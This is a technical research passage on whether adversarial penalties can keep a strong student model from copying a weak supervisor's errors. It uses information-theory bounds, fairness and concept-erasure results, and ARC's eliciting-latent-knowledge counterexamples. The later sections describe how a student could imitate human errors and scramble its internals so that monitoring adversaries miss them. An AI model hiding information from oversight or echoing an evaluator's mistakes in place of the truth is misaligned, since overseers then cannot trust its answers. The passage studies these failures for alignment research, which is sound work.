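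Hiding the attribute always reduces fit by at least I(w;e), the information that the label carries about the error. Coban and colleagues also show that the loss equals this minimum only if each label is either equally likely in both groups or never occurs in one of them. Case B doesn't meet that condition, which is why removing 0.018 bits of leakage reduces fit by 0.135 bits, more than seven times as much. According to a result the paper cites, encoding many questions together would bring the loss per question down towards 0.018 bits, but a student that answers one question at a time can't do this.

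In Case B, if a student satisfies both the output-only adversary and the adversary with the true answers, its output gives no information about bugs. Bugs are present in 75% of the mislabeled pieces and 43.75% of the correctly labeled ones. If the adversary with the true answers learns nothing, how often the student gives a particular output depends only on whether the code has a bug. If the output-only adversary also learns nothing, that output must be equally common in the mislabeled and correctly labeled groups. Because the two groups contain different shares of buggy code, this is possible only if the student gives the output equally often for buggy and clean code.

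Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove this for any features and any two groups with different base rates. They also show how much the features can keep if they satisfy the conditions only approximately. For yes/no answers, take the share of buggy code that the student flags, minus the share of clean code that it flags. This difference is 1 for a perfect student and 0 for a useless one, and it obeys

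difference ≤ (overall gap + largest gap within a true answer) / |p₀ − p₁|

Here, the gaps are differences between how often the student says "yes" to mislabeled pieces and to correctly labeled ones, and the base rates are shares of code with bugs. The base rates differ by 0.3125 in Case B, so a perfect student's gaps must add up to at least 0.3125. The truthful student's gaps add up to exactly that, all of it from the overall gap, which only the output-only adversary penalizes. In experiments on three datasets, most of the fair representations that Matsui Smola and Smola trained fell well short of this limit.

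*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures how much information about the entire input an internal representation can keep after a concept is erased. The upper limit is H(x|a), the entropy of the input x given the erased concept a, though for some data no erasure method can reach it. If the question determines whether the supervisor errs, erasing the error therefore removes at least 0.72 bits, out of perhaps thousands in a long question. Even this minimum loss matters, because the representation can't keep both the weak label and the true answer, which together reveal the error. In Case A it could keep either one in full, and the constraint does not favor the true answer.

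Other recent work relaxes the ideal conditions. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) bounds what a representation can retain when it has a limited number of bits and may leak a little information. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) derives limits for finite samples that hold even when the base rates are equal. The conclusion that Case A loses no accuracy assumes unlimited data, so it may be too optimistic for a student trained on a few thousand labels.

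### How errors differ from protected groups

The theorems carry over because they treat target and attribute as any two related variables. The reasons for wanting invariance carry over less well.

An applicant's gender stays the same whatever the bank decides to predict, but the error depends on the training target because it is the difference between that target and the truth. Retraining the supervisor therefore changes both the target and the error "groups". This dependence explains why the difference in base rates reaches 1 once the true answer is fixed, which fairness researchers treat as a limiting case. It also explains why invariance can reduce accuracy by different amounts for two equally accurate supervisors, as in Cases A and B.

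The census records include everyone's gender, but developers know which labels are wrong only for the questions they have checked. Suppose they check 300 labels in Case B and find about 60 errors. The true difference in base rates is 0.19, and their estimate of it would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.13. The loss from full invariance could then be from 0.04 to 0.23 bits. They would have estimated only this one number, and would still not know which of the unchecked questions the supervisor gets wrong.

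Finally, demographic parity can be worth having for its own sake. A bank might accept more mistakes in exchange for equal approval rates, which the law or its customers may demand. In weak-to-strong training, nobody is treated unfairly when a student answers differently on the questions its supervisor got wrong, so hiding the errors is useful only if it makes the student's answers more truthful. Fitting partly wrong labels less closely doesn't necessarily make the student less accurate. Case A would be ideal for a bank, because invariance wouldn't reduce accuracy, but in weak-to-strong training it means that a student can copy all 200 errors without penalty.

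## What the combined objective selects when the adversary is ideal

The penalty weight λ determines how training resolves the conflict between fitting the weak labels and hiding the supervisor's errors. To see what each value selects, we assume unlimited data, a student that can learn any rule for answering questions, and an adversary that always plays its best response. For now, we also assume that the student can work out both the true answer and the supervisor's label from the question.

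Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, analyzed a contest of this kind, in which a network has to hide an attribute of its input. With unlimited capacity, their adversary reaches its lowest possible loss, and the contest becomes an ordinary minimization for the network. In weak-to-strong training, the student's own loss also falls to its minimum, H(w|s), once its confidence matches how often the labels agree with it. The student therefore minimizes

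H(w|s) + λ × (bits the adversary gains about e)

Like Louppe and colleagues, Xie and colleagues distinguish the case where a network can satisfy both terms at once, which they call a win-win equilibrium, from the case where the terms conflict. Label errors can lead to either case, depending on the adversary's inputs.

### The threshold at λ = 1

The earlier bound for an adversary given the true label used the fact that, on yes/no questions, H(w|s,y) = H(w|y) − I(s;e|y). Since H(w|s) = H(w|s,y) + I(w;y|s), adding the penalty gives

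H(w|s) + λ × I(s;e|y) = H(w|y) + (λ − 1) × I(s;e|y) + I(w;y|s)

The noise floor, H(w|y), is the same for every student. The last term measures how much knowing the true answer would improve a prediction of the label from the student's output. It is never negative, and it is zero both for a perfect imitator and for a truthful student with the right confidence. The sign of λ − 1 therefore determines which of these two students the objective selects.

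When λ < 1, the student lowers its loss by revealing as much as possible. The most it can reveal is H(w|y), and only an output that determines the weak label reveals that much while keeping the last term at zero. Perfect imitation is therefore optimal, with a loss of λ × H(w|y).

When λ > 1, the minimum is H(w|y), and a student reaches it only if both variable terms are zero. The student's output and the true answer then each give no information about the weak label beyond what the other gives. If the student gave the same output for some buggy code and some clean code, the label would have to be "yes" with the same probability for both kinds of code. That is impossible if the supervisor's labels carry any information about bugs, so the output must determine the true answer.

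At λ = 1, every student whose last term is zero has the same cost. In Case A, where the supervisor mislabels 20% of both groups, the costs in bits are:

| Student in Case A | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label with certainty | 0.361 | 0.722 | 1.444 |
| True answer, but copies the label on 100 random questions | 0.686 | 0.722 | 0.794 |
| Copies 100 errors, 90% confidence | 0.603 | 0.738 | 1.007 |
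| True answer, 80% confidence | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for λ = 0, where there is no penalty. It considers agents that always act optimally for their training objective, even when conditions change. If the evaluator who scores their answers makes mistakes that the agents can learn to predict, every such agent ends up giving the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. The threshold shows that a weak penalty does not change this outcome, and the ideal student is still a perfect imitator at λ = 0.9.

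The threshold of λ = 1 depends on measuring both terms in the same units and averaging them over the same kind of questions. Suppose the supervisor errs on 20% of the training questions but only 10% of the questions checked for the adversary. Imitation then has a loss of 0.469λ, because there is less to reveal on the checked questions, while truth still has a loss of 0.722. Truth therefore has the lower loss only when λ is above about 1.54.

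Even when "truth wins", the student's rounded answers can be false, because its output is a forecast of the supervisor's label. Suppose a supervisor misses 60% of bugs and raises false alarms on 10% of clean code. Above the threshold, the student outputs a 40% probability of "yes" (buggy) for every buggy piece of code and 10% for every clean one. Anyone who knows what the two probabilities correspond to can recover the truth, but both round to "no". The rounded answers are always true only if the supervisor is right more than half the time on buggy code and more than half the time on clean code.

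With more than two possible answers, the objective has another term, −I(s;w|e,y), which rewards the student for revealing which wrong answer the supervisor would give. The threshold stays at 1. Above it, the best student for the earlier four-option supervisor reveals which wrong option the supervisor would choose if it erred, but not whether it erred. This student's loss is H(e|y), which is below the noise floor.

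### Why λ works like a switch

The best available students lie on a straight line. In Case A the line runs from truth, with a loss of 0.722 and nothing revealed, to imitation, with no loss and 0.722 bits revealed. Each bit of improvement in fit reveals exactly one bit about the errors, so if λ makes the first such exchange worthwhile, it makes all of them worthwhile. A gradually heavier penalty therefore doesn't produce a gradually more truthful student.

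Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found the same behavior in the information bottleneck, a method that keeps information about a target while storing as little as possible about the input. A weight β sets the penalty on storage. When the input fully determines the target, every β between 0 and 1 selects an output that copies the target, and at β = 1 a range of outputs tie. To fix this, they square the storage term, so that the penalty per unit rises with the amount stored.

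Squaring the adversary's gain would have a similar effect. Let R be the number of bits revealed and μ the new penalty weight. Along the line in Case A, the student minimizes 0.722 − R + μR², which is lowest at R = 1/(2μ) when that value lies on the line. With μ = 2 it reveals 0.25 bits, and with μ = 10 it reveals 0.05. No finite μ brings R to zero, because a small enough leak adds almost nothing to the penalty. The squared penalty offers finer control but loses the original penalty's one good property, that it selects full truth at any λ above 1.

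The points between the ends are also ambiguous. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that every point on their curve includes a trivial solution, a random mixture of two simple outputs. The equivalent here is a student that copies the weak label on a random 33% of questions and gives the true answer on the rest. It has a loss of 0.485 bits, leaks 0.236 bits, and gets about 65 of 1,000 questions wrong. The earlier student, which identified the hard questions and lowered its confidence on them, got none wrong but had the same loss and leakage, so the objective scores the two students equally.

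The coefficient of one also appears in work on memorization. In the decomposition that Harutyunyan and colleagues use, adding the stored label noise back to the loss with a coefficient of one exactly cancels the benefit of memorizing it, leaving only D, the student's distance from the labels' actual distribution given the question, to minimize. The arithmetic is the same as for the adversary, but the result is different. If the supervisor's errors follow from the question, a student with D = 0 is an imitator, whatever the coefficient.

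Achille and Soatto tested the switch in that setting. They trained networks on images with completely random labels, with a penalty of β per bit of information in the weights. In theory, the best network memorizes every label when β is below 1 and none when β is above 1. They could penalize only a computable upper bound on the information, but three different architectures trained on 10,000 images all changed abruptly from memorizing to not memorizing at or slightly below β = 1.

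Networks trained on the images' real labels could still fit the data over a wide range of β above 1, because learning a general relation takes much less information than memorizing. A weak supervisor's systematic errors also follow a general relation, so a penalty on information in the weights would still let the student learn them.

### The output-only adversary never selects truth

In Case A, imitation has zero loss and zero penalty, so it minimizes the combined objective at every λ. This is a win-win equilibrium in the sense of Xie and colleagues.

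Case B, where the supervisor misses 30% of bugs and raises false alarms on 10% of clean code, has a trade-off. The table compares the imitator, the truthful student, the three-valued output that hides the errors completely, and a student that hides them partly by using the third output on only 10% of the code. That third output assigns "yes" a probability of 84%. Of the pieces of code that receive it, the supervisor wrongly labeled 16% "no" and correctly labeled the rest "yes".

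| Student in Case B | Cost in bits | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 10 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation | 0.018λ | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.177 | 80% |
| Errors partly hidden | 0.064 + 0.0055λ | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.119 | 81.6% |
| Errors fully hidden | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 83.75% |
| Perfect truth | 0.675 + 0.047λ | 0.722 | 0.862 | 1.143 | 100% |

Truth does worse than imitation on the combined objective at every λ, as expected from its position on the information plane. Partial hiding at the right level beats imitation from λ ≈ 4.2, and the fully hidden output beats it only from λ ≈ 7.6.

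To find that value, think of each of the student's outputs as a mix of four kinds of question: label "yes" or "no", and right or wrong. Score every possible mix by its uncertainty about the label minus λ times its uncertainty about the error. The best student divides the questions into the mixes with the lowest average score. Hsu, Asoodeh and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems*, give an algorithm based on this kind of geometry for a related problem, in which the output depends on the target alone. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) uses a similar approach to get exact formulas in simple cases. With only four kinds of question the search is easy, but *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) proves that such problems have no efficient general solution unless P = NP. (The privacy funnel is the task of keeping an output useful while revealing as little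 as possible about a private attribute.)

When λ is above 4.2, the best trade-offs lie on a curve, and increasing λ gradually moves the student along it toward the fully hidden output. The student never reaches that output, because near zero leakage, a little more leakage adds almost nothing to the penalty and still improves the fit. Even at the end of the curve, the student answers only 83.75% of questions correctly, 3.75 points more than its supervisor.

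Truth also loses for every other supervisor on yes/no questions, as long as the student can predict the supervisor's individual errors. Its cost is H(w|y) + λ × I(y;e). Since H(w|y) equals H(e|y), we can write this in two ways:

(1 − λ) × H(e|y) + λ × H(e)

H(e) + (λ − 1) × I(y;e)

When λ is below 1, we can use the upper expression. Imitation has a loss of λ × I(w;e), which is at most λ × H(e), so the truthful student's loss is higher by at least (1 − λ) × H(e|y). When λ is 1 or more, the lower expression is at least H(e). The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved implies that a student can hide the errors completely with a loss of Δ × H(e), where Δ is the difference in how often the supervisor says "yes" when right and when wrong. Δ is below 1 unless every question has the same true answer, so this student has a lower loss than the truthful one.

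The result applies to the example with rare bugs, where the output-only penalty seemed to penalize the right student. With 100 buggy pieces in 1,000 and 20% of each group mislabeled, the combined objective is about 0.36λ for imitation and 0.722 for truth, so truth beats imitation once λ passes 2. But the supervisor says "yes" on 10% of the pieces it labels correctly and 90% of those it mislabels, so Δ is 0.8, and a student can hide the errors with an objective of only 0.578 bits. Since this is lower than the value for truth, the objective selects something other than truth even when the penalty correctly rules out imitation.

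### An adversary that reads the representation

In standard language models, the internal representation r identifies the whole question, so a penalty on r matters only if the student can discard information, for example because r must pass through a narrow or noisy layer. In that case, the penalty doesn't have the intended effect but a different one.

Suppose r determines the weak label, as it must if the student fits the labels perfectly. We can then derive the adversary's gain in three steps.

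1. Adding w to r changes nothing, so I(r;e) = I(r,w;e).
2. Information adds up in sequence, so I(r,w;e) = I(w;e) + I(r;e|w).
3. Once the weak label is known, the error and the truth determine each other, so I(r;e|w) = I(r;y|w).

Therefore

I(r;e) = I(w;e) + I(r;y|w)

The supervisor determines the first part. The second is the information about the truth that the student's representation contains beyond what the weak label provides, and the penalty grows by λ for each bit of it. If the adversary gains nothing, both parts must be zero, so the representation contains no information about the truth beyond the weak label.

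In Case A, a representation that encodes both the label and the truth incurs a penalty of 0.722λ, while one that encodes only the label incurs none. Encoding the truth doesn't improve the fit, so any positive λ is enough to remove it. In Case B, I(w;e) is 0.018 bits, so any representation that determines the label also carries some information about the errors. But as long as the student still fits the labels perfectly, removing the truth reduces the penalty by 0.704λ.

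Achille and Soatto prove a general result with the same structure. They call a variable a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the label the network must predict. A representation that keeps everything relevant to that label is as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it keeps nothing else. In Case A the supervisor's errors are independent of its labels, so they are a nuisance in this sense, and such a representation keeps no information about the truth beyond what the supervisor's labels provide.

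With an output-only adversary in Case A, the student would also imitate the supervisor, but its activations could still contain useful information about the truth. Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels made true answers easier to recover from a student's activations. If an ideal penalty were applied to the representation in Case A, however, no classifier trained on those activations could be right more than 80% of the time, because they would reveal only the supervisor's label.

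The Alignment Research Center described a similar failure in its prize contest. Some entrants proposed compressing the prediction model's state before the reporter receives it, keeping enough to answer a large set of questions while making it hard to reconstruct the camera footage. They hoped the reporter would find it harder to simulate a person if it had less information about what that person would see. The Center's counterexample is a compressor that runs the human simulator itself. It computes what a person would believe and stores only that, so it passes on the person's errors. It also compresses better than any compressor that would help a direct translator, because it can discard whatever means nothing to the person.

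The proposals penalized reconstructing the footage rather than predicting the errors, but in both cases the truth is information that the training answers don't require. The Center doubted that its compressor was computationally feasible, since the simplest version would have to list every possible world. It expected a practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. That doubt is less reassuring when the supervisor is a small language model, because a student needs little computation to reproduce what a small model does.

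Giving the adversary the true label avoids the problem. The adversary then gains I(r;e|y), and the threshold argument applies to r as it did to s. Above λ = 1, the best representation determines the truth and contains no other information about the labels. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) shows that this protection extends to any classifier later built on the representation. With a suitable measure of success, an ideal adversary that sees r and y scores at least as high as the equalized-odds gap of any such classifier, because it could use the classifier's answers as its guesses. If the adversary gains nothing from r, no later classifier that reads only r can treat mislabeled questions differently from correctly labeled ones with the same true answer.

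### When errors depend on difficulty

So far we have assumed that the student can predict every one of the supervisor's labels exactly. More realistically, it can tell which questions are hard for the supervisor but not which of those the supervisor will get wrong. If the question still determines the truth, the threshold is still 1 for an adversary that has the true label. The student gives the best possible forecast of the supervisor's label from the question below that threshold, and the true answer with a confidence that doesn't vary with difficulty above it.

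In the earlier example with 40% errors on the hard half of the questions, the student answers correctly on both sides of the threshold, and the penalty only removes the difference in confidence. In the example with 80% errors on a hard quarter of the questions, crossing the threshold raises the student's accuracy from 75% to 100%.

The proof that an output-only adversary never selects truth does not hold in general, because it assumes a student that can locate individual errors. In the example with 40% errors, spread evenly over both true answers, the student can hide the errors from this adversary only if each output covers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The best way to do that while fitting the labels is to give the true answer with 80% confidence. The combined objective selects truth above λ = 1 for this adversary as well.

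When the supervisor gets 80% of the hard questions wrong, the truthful student loses again. A student can instead give the supervisor's likely label to every question, always at 95% confidence. If true answers are balanced, the supervisor's error rate is 20% whether the student answers "yes" or "no", so the answers give the adversary no information about the errors. This student's loss is 0.286 bits at every λ, compared with 0.722 for the truthful student, and it gets all the hard questions wrong.

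The threshold becomes less reliable when the student is also unsure of some answers. Suppose half of the questions are easy for both models. On the hard half, the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time and the student's best guess is wrong 10% of the time. The two models' mistakes are unrelated and equally common for either true answer. An adversary with the true labels can learn from the student's own mistakes, since a wrong answer shows that the question was hard.

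| Student that is unsure on hard questions | Cost in bits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, less confident on hard questions | 0.491 + 0.236λ | 95% |
| Best guess, same confidence everywhere | 0.741 + 0.008λ | 95% |
| Also gives wrong answers to 10% of easy questions | 0.827 | 90% |

The student in the bottom row reveals nothing, because its mistakes are equally common on easy and hard questions. It has the lowest loss of the three once λ exceeds about 10.6. Any λ above 1 therefore works equally well for a student that can answer every question correctly, but a very large λ can make a less capable student worse, because that student can lower its loss by giving wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly.

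Difficulty also affects which errors are available to the adversary. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that judges whether code is correct and is trained on an engineer's assessments. If the engineer is right about all the training code but would miss subtle bugs elsewhere, the agent does equally well in training by giving correct answers or by giving the engineer's answers. They prove that any training method that doesn't favor one such strategy over the other may produce the agent that simulates the engineer. An error-predicting penalty doesn't favor either one here, because it is zero for every student when the checked questions contain no errors, as with the trusted examples in the measurement-tampering datasets.

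## What changes when the adversary is limited and learns during training

An ideal adversary immediately gives its best response to every student. A real one is a network of limited size that learns from a limited number of examples while the student keeps changing. Training may therefore not reach the minimum of the combined objective, and the adversary may miss information that the student reveals.

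### Taking turns

Louppe and colleagues train the two networks in alternation. Adapted to weak-to-strong training, each round has two steps.

1. Freeze the student. Run it on a batch of checked questions and adjust the adversary's weights so that it gives a higher probability to what the supervisor actually did. Repeat this K times with new batches.
2. Freeze the adversary. Adjust the student's weights by one step to reduce its loss on the weak labels plus λ times the adversary's success.

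In the second step, the student faces an adversary that can't respond. The student can reduce its penalty by revealing less or by misleading that particular adversary. For example, the supervisor described earlier is always right on 500 easy questions and wrong on 40% of 500 hard ones. The student gives true answers, with 99% confidence on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. The adversary has learned to forecast a 1% chance of supervisor error when the student's confidence is 99%, and a 40% chance when it is 60%. Now suppose the student swaps its two confidence levels.

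| | Loss on weak labels | Adversary's success | Objective at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| After the swap, adversary frozen | 1.70 | −0.98 | −0.26 |
| After the swap, adversary retrained | 1.70 | 0.24 | 2.17 |

After the swap, the student's confidence still separates easy questions from hard ones, and the student is worse off than before once the adversary has caught up. The swap nevertheless looks like a large improvement against the frozen adversary, because that adversary's forecasts are now worse than always predicting the overall error rate. Small student steps and a large K reduce this risk.

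A perfectly sharp adversary causes a different problem. It can separate easy from hard questions just as well when the student's confidence levels are 79% and 81% as when they are 60% and 99%, so bringing the levels closer together doesn't reduce the penalty until they are equal. Noise in the student's output, or a limit on how strongly the adversary can react to small differences, would make the penalty fall gradually, so some weakness in the adversary can help training.

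Even small steps can fail to settle. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their simplest example, one player controls a number u and tries to increase the product uv, while the other controls v and tries to reduce it. The equilibrium is at u = v = 0. With a step size of ½, each round consists of

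u ← u + ½v, then v ← v − ½u

Starting from (35, 35), the players move to (52.5, 8.75), then to about (56.9, −19.7), and keep circling the equilibrium. They never reach it, because 2u² + 2v² + uv stays at 6,125 and would be zero at the equilibrium. If they move simultaneously instead, their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 25% every round.

The student and adversary have curved cross-entropy losses, which tend to damp cycles in training. But even for games with strong curvature, the convergence results for alternating updates reviewed in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) hold only when training starts close to a solution. In *Controlled-Minimax* (2026), the standard method gets stuck in a cycle on a minimal test game, while a version with added feedback control spirals in to the equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*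 (2022) gives a simple game, about classifiers whose inputs an opponent can alter, in which play may never converge even when each side makes its best response in turn.

### What "Learning to Pivot" proves

Louppe and colleagues prove a proposition about the minimum of their objective, not about how training reaches it. The objective is the classifier's loss on the target t minus the adversary's loss on the nuisance parameter a. The classifier's input is x and its output is s.

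1. For any fixed classifier, the best adversary's loss is H(a|s).
2. The classifier's loss is at least H(t|x), and H(a|s) is at most H(a).
3. The objective is therefore at least H(t|x) − H(a). It equals this value only if the classifier is as accurate as possible and its output is independent of a.

So if any classifier reaches the bound, minimizing the objective yields one that is both accurate and independent. The proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity and that the adversary is optimal. Louppe and colleagues point out that convergence remains unproven when the adversary gets only a finite number of steps per round.

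For label errors, the target is w and the nuisance parameter is e. If the question determines the weak label, H(w|x) is zero, and only a perfect imitator whose output is independent of the errors can reach the bound. Case A has such an imitator, so the assumption holds there, but following the proposition then means imitating the weak labels. If the adversary has the true label, a student can fit as well as possible and reveal nothing about the errors only if H(w|x) = H(w|y), meaning that the question gives no more information about the weak label than the true answer does. The errors are then purely random, and the truthful student already fits the weak labels on new questions as well as any student can.

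Louppe and colleagues used a small example in which no classifier can reach the bound. The data were two clouds of points, one with an uncertain position. They first trained a classifier alone, then added the adversary. The classifier's loss rose at first as its output became less dependent on the position, and later began to fall. At the end of training, a slight dependence remained and the objective was still above the ideal value.

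Their physics experiment varied λ. The task was to distinguish jets of particles produced by W bosons from ordinary jets, and the nuisance parameter was pileup, the debris from other simultaneous collisions. The researchers applied the adversary only to ordinary jets, because they needed independence from pileup only there. They judged each classifier by the statistical significance with which it could reveal a new particle, given the uncertainty about pileup. This measure peaked at 7 without the adversary. It rose to about 7.8 at λ = 10 and was lower again at λ = 500, where the classifier lost too much accuracy.

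The best λ in that experiment depended on a goal outside the training objective. For a weak-to-strong student, the corresponding goal is accuracy on true labels, so a developer would need some questions with checked answers to choose λ as well as to train the adversary.

### How weakness moves the threshold

An ideal adversary with the true label makes truth the better choice once λ passes 1. Suppose that a weaker adversary always recovers a fixed fraction η of the available information about the errors. The student then minimizes

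H(w|s) + λη × I(s;e|y) = H(w|y) + (λη − 1) × I(s;e|y) + I(w;y|s)

This is the earlier identity with λη in place of λ. The sign of λη − 1 now decides between imitation and truth, so truth wins only if

λ > 1/η

λ must be above 2 if the adversary finds half of the information, and above 10 if it finds a tenth. In Case A at λ = 2, an adversary with η = 0.3 would give a perfect imitator a penalty of 2 × 0.3 × 0.722, or 0.433 bits, which is less than the truthful student's loss of 0.722.

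The fraction η that a real adversary recovers varies with the form in which the student reveals the errors. If the student can express the same information in several ways that fit the labels equally well, training favors the one from which the adversary recovers least. The formula should then use the lowest η that the student can achieve. If that value is zero, no penalty weight is high enough to stop the student from revealing the errors.

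How much the student can hide depends on where the adversary looks. On yes/no questions, an adversary that sees the student's probabilities and the true answer can follow a fixed rule that needs no training. It takes the probability that the student gives to the false answer and uses it as the forecast that the supervisor erred. The weak label is the false answer exactly when the supervisor erred, so this forecast has the same loss as the student's own forecast of the label, L. The adversary therefore gains

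H(w|y) − L

which is the minimum that the student must reveal. For the student in Case A that copies 100 errors with 90% confidence, the rule finds 0.253 of the 0.269 bits, so η is 0.94.

The student can still escape the fixed rule by lowering its confidence. If it copies every label in Case A at about 61% confidence, its loss is 0.722 bits, exactly at the noise floor, so the rule gains nothing. But an adversary that can learn to rescale the student's confidence would recover all 0.722 bits, because the student disagrees with the truth on exactly the mislabeled questions. This adversary needs very little computing power, as long as its training keeps pace with the student's and the checked questions resemble the rest.

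A low η is more likely when the adversary reads the student's internal representation, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Long written answers may be as hard for the adversary to read, because they can carry information in many more ways than a single probability can.

### Attributes that survive a defeated adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to predict an attribute from a network's internal representation shows that the information is gone. They trained networks to classify tweets, for example by sentiment, while an adversary tried to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the representation. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, they froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the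 same attribute.

In the sentiment task, adversarial training removed some of the information about race, but not all of it. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, as if no information remained. The attacker reached 56.0% with the same architecture and the same training and test examples, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. An attacker on a network trained without the adversary reached 64.5%.

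| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the second row, the adversary's own accuracy was 53.9%. On a balanced attribute, that corresponds to at least 0.004 bits of information, and the attacker's 63.1% corresponds to at least 0.050. So the adversary was extracting, roughly, less than a tenth of the information the attacker could extract. By the 1/η rule, an error-predicting adversary that weak would need a λ of about 11 or more. Such a large λ may be impractical, since at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never rose above chance on its own task.

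Elazar and Goldberg also tried stronger adversaries. Larger ones helped on some tasks but not others. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the main network could no longer learn the task. When they made race and sentiment correlated, which is closer to the relation between labels and their errors, the attacker reached 60.6% after standard adversarial training. Enlarging the adversary in this setting increased the leakage.

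An adversary can also fail to detect a feature that the network still uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a network that should predict profession and ignore gender. It has one feature for each and must combine them into a single number. It can use the profession feature alone or mix in some of the gender feature. In both cases a linear adversary guesses gender at chance and the network predicts profession perfectly. But the mixed version can leave a wider margin between the decision boundary and the nearest examples, and training favors wide margins. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a mixed solution exists when the two labels are correlated in a particular way, and that under further assumptions it scores better on the combined objective.

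Their experiments measured how much a classifier relied on the unwanted concept by testing it on examples where the usual correlation is broken. When the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the concept was the presence of negation words, adversarial training reduced this reliance but left it well above zero. On three other datasets, it produced no significant reduction. They also applied adversarial training to a classifier that did not rely on the concept at all, and within a few iterations the classifier began to rely on it.

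A related method, null-space projection, did the most damage to useful features. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues started from classifiers that ignored the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. But accuracy on the contradiction task fell to the 50% expected from guessing whenever task and concept were correlated, and accuracy on two tweet datasets fell below 60%. The concept classifiers had relied partly on task features, so the projection deleted those too.

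An adversary that reads a student's representation could do similar damage. For example, if the supervisor errs mostly on multithreaded code, the adversary can predict errors by recognizing such code. The penalty then discourages the student from representing whether code is multithreaded, which is information it needs to find the bugs.

### Erasure without a trained adversary

More recent methods replace the adversary with a fixed measure of dependence. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) project a language model's representations onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the distributions for the different groups become indistinguishable. The number of dimensions controls how much information the projection removes.

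Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimize a statistic that, with suitable settings and unlimited data, is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. They compared their method with five earlier ones on the language model BERT, fine-tuned for three tasks. With the best earlier method on each task, nonlinear attackers still scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. The new method brought them close to chance, but the loss of task accuracy depended on the model. With representations from a more capable 7-billion-parameter model, and with profession labels available during erasure, removing gender reduced accuracy on professions only mildly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model has entangled gender and profession, not only how they are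 related in the world.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses the same kind of statistic but adds a second network that must reconstruct the original representation from the erased one plus the attribute. This forces the erased version to keep everything except the attribute. On BERT, an attacker's accuracy on gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while accuracy on profession stayed at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy under Akbari and colleagues' method was 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

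The theory behind this result covers representations that reconstruct the original perfectly and are exactly independent of the attribute, but training may not produce such a representation. The theory also assumes that everything else in the input is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues found that small violations of this assumption did little harm in a simulation, but label errors violate it badly when the question determines whether the supervisor errs.

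A fixed statistic would still solve part of the problem for an error-predicting penalty, because the student couldn't lower the penalty by exploiting an out-of-date adversary. But it would be less reliable when computed from a few hundred checked questions than from the large datasets in these experiments.

### The scrambled simulator

The adversaries that Elazar and Goldberg defeated missed information that another network of the same size could find. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to its contestants' penalties is a human simulator whose internals are scrambled so that no practical adversary could use the information in them.

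1. Predicting what a person would say is much simpler and faster than working out the truth and translating it into human terms.
2. Any program has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but whose inner workings are of no use for other tasks. In the extreme case, a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation would make the program usable only as a black box. Many researchers consider the technique possible, and milder scrambling would be enough to defeat the proposals in the contest.
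3. If the difference in the first part is large enough, the scrambled simulator is still simpler and faster than the truthful reporter.

Training that favors simple, fast solutions and penalizes readable simulators would then select the scrambled one. Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 10 units, scrambling adds 20, and the truthful reporter needs 100. The scrambled simulator, at 30 units, is much simpler than the truthful reporter. If the truthful reporter needed only 25, the penalty would work, because the scrambled simulator would be the more complex of the two.

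So the counterexample works only if the gap in simplicity is larger than the complexity that scrambling adds. The Center wanted methods that would work even under pessimistic assumptions, so it did not have to show that the gap is typical or that ordinary training would find such a program. The gap is less plausible for current students trained on small models' labels than for a future student that predicts people well and works on questions whose true answers are hard to compute.

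Scrambling also can't hide a close fit from an adversary that compares the student's yes/no outputs with true answers, because even the fixed rule can detect the fit from that comparison. The counterexample therefore applies to penalties on the student's internals, which a developer would want mainly for questions that nobody can check.

### The nearest experiments on weak-to-strong students

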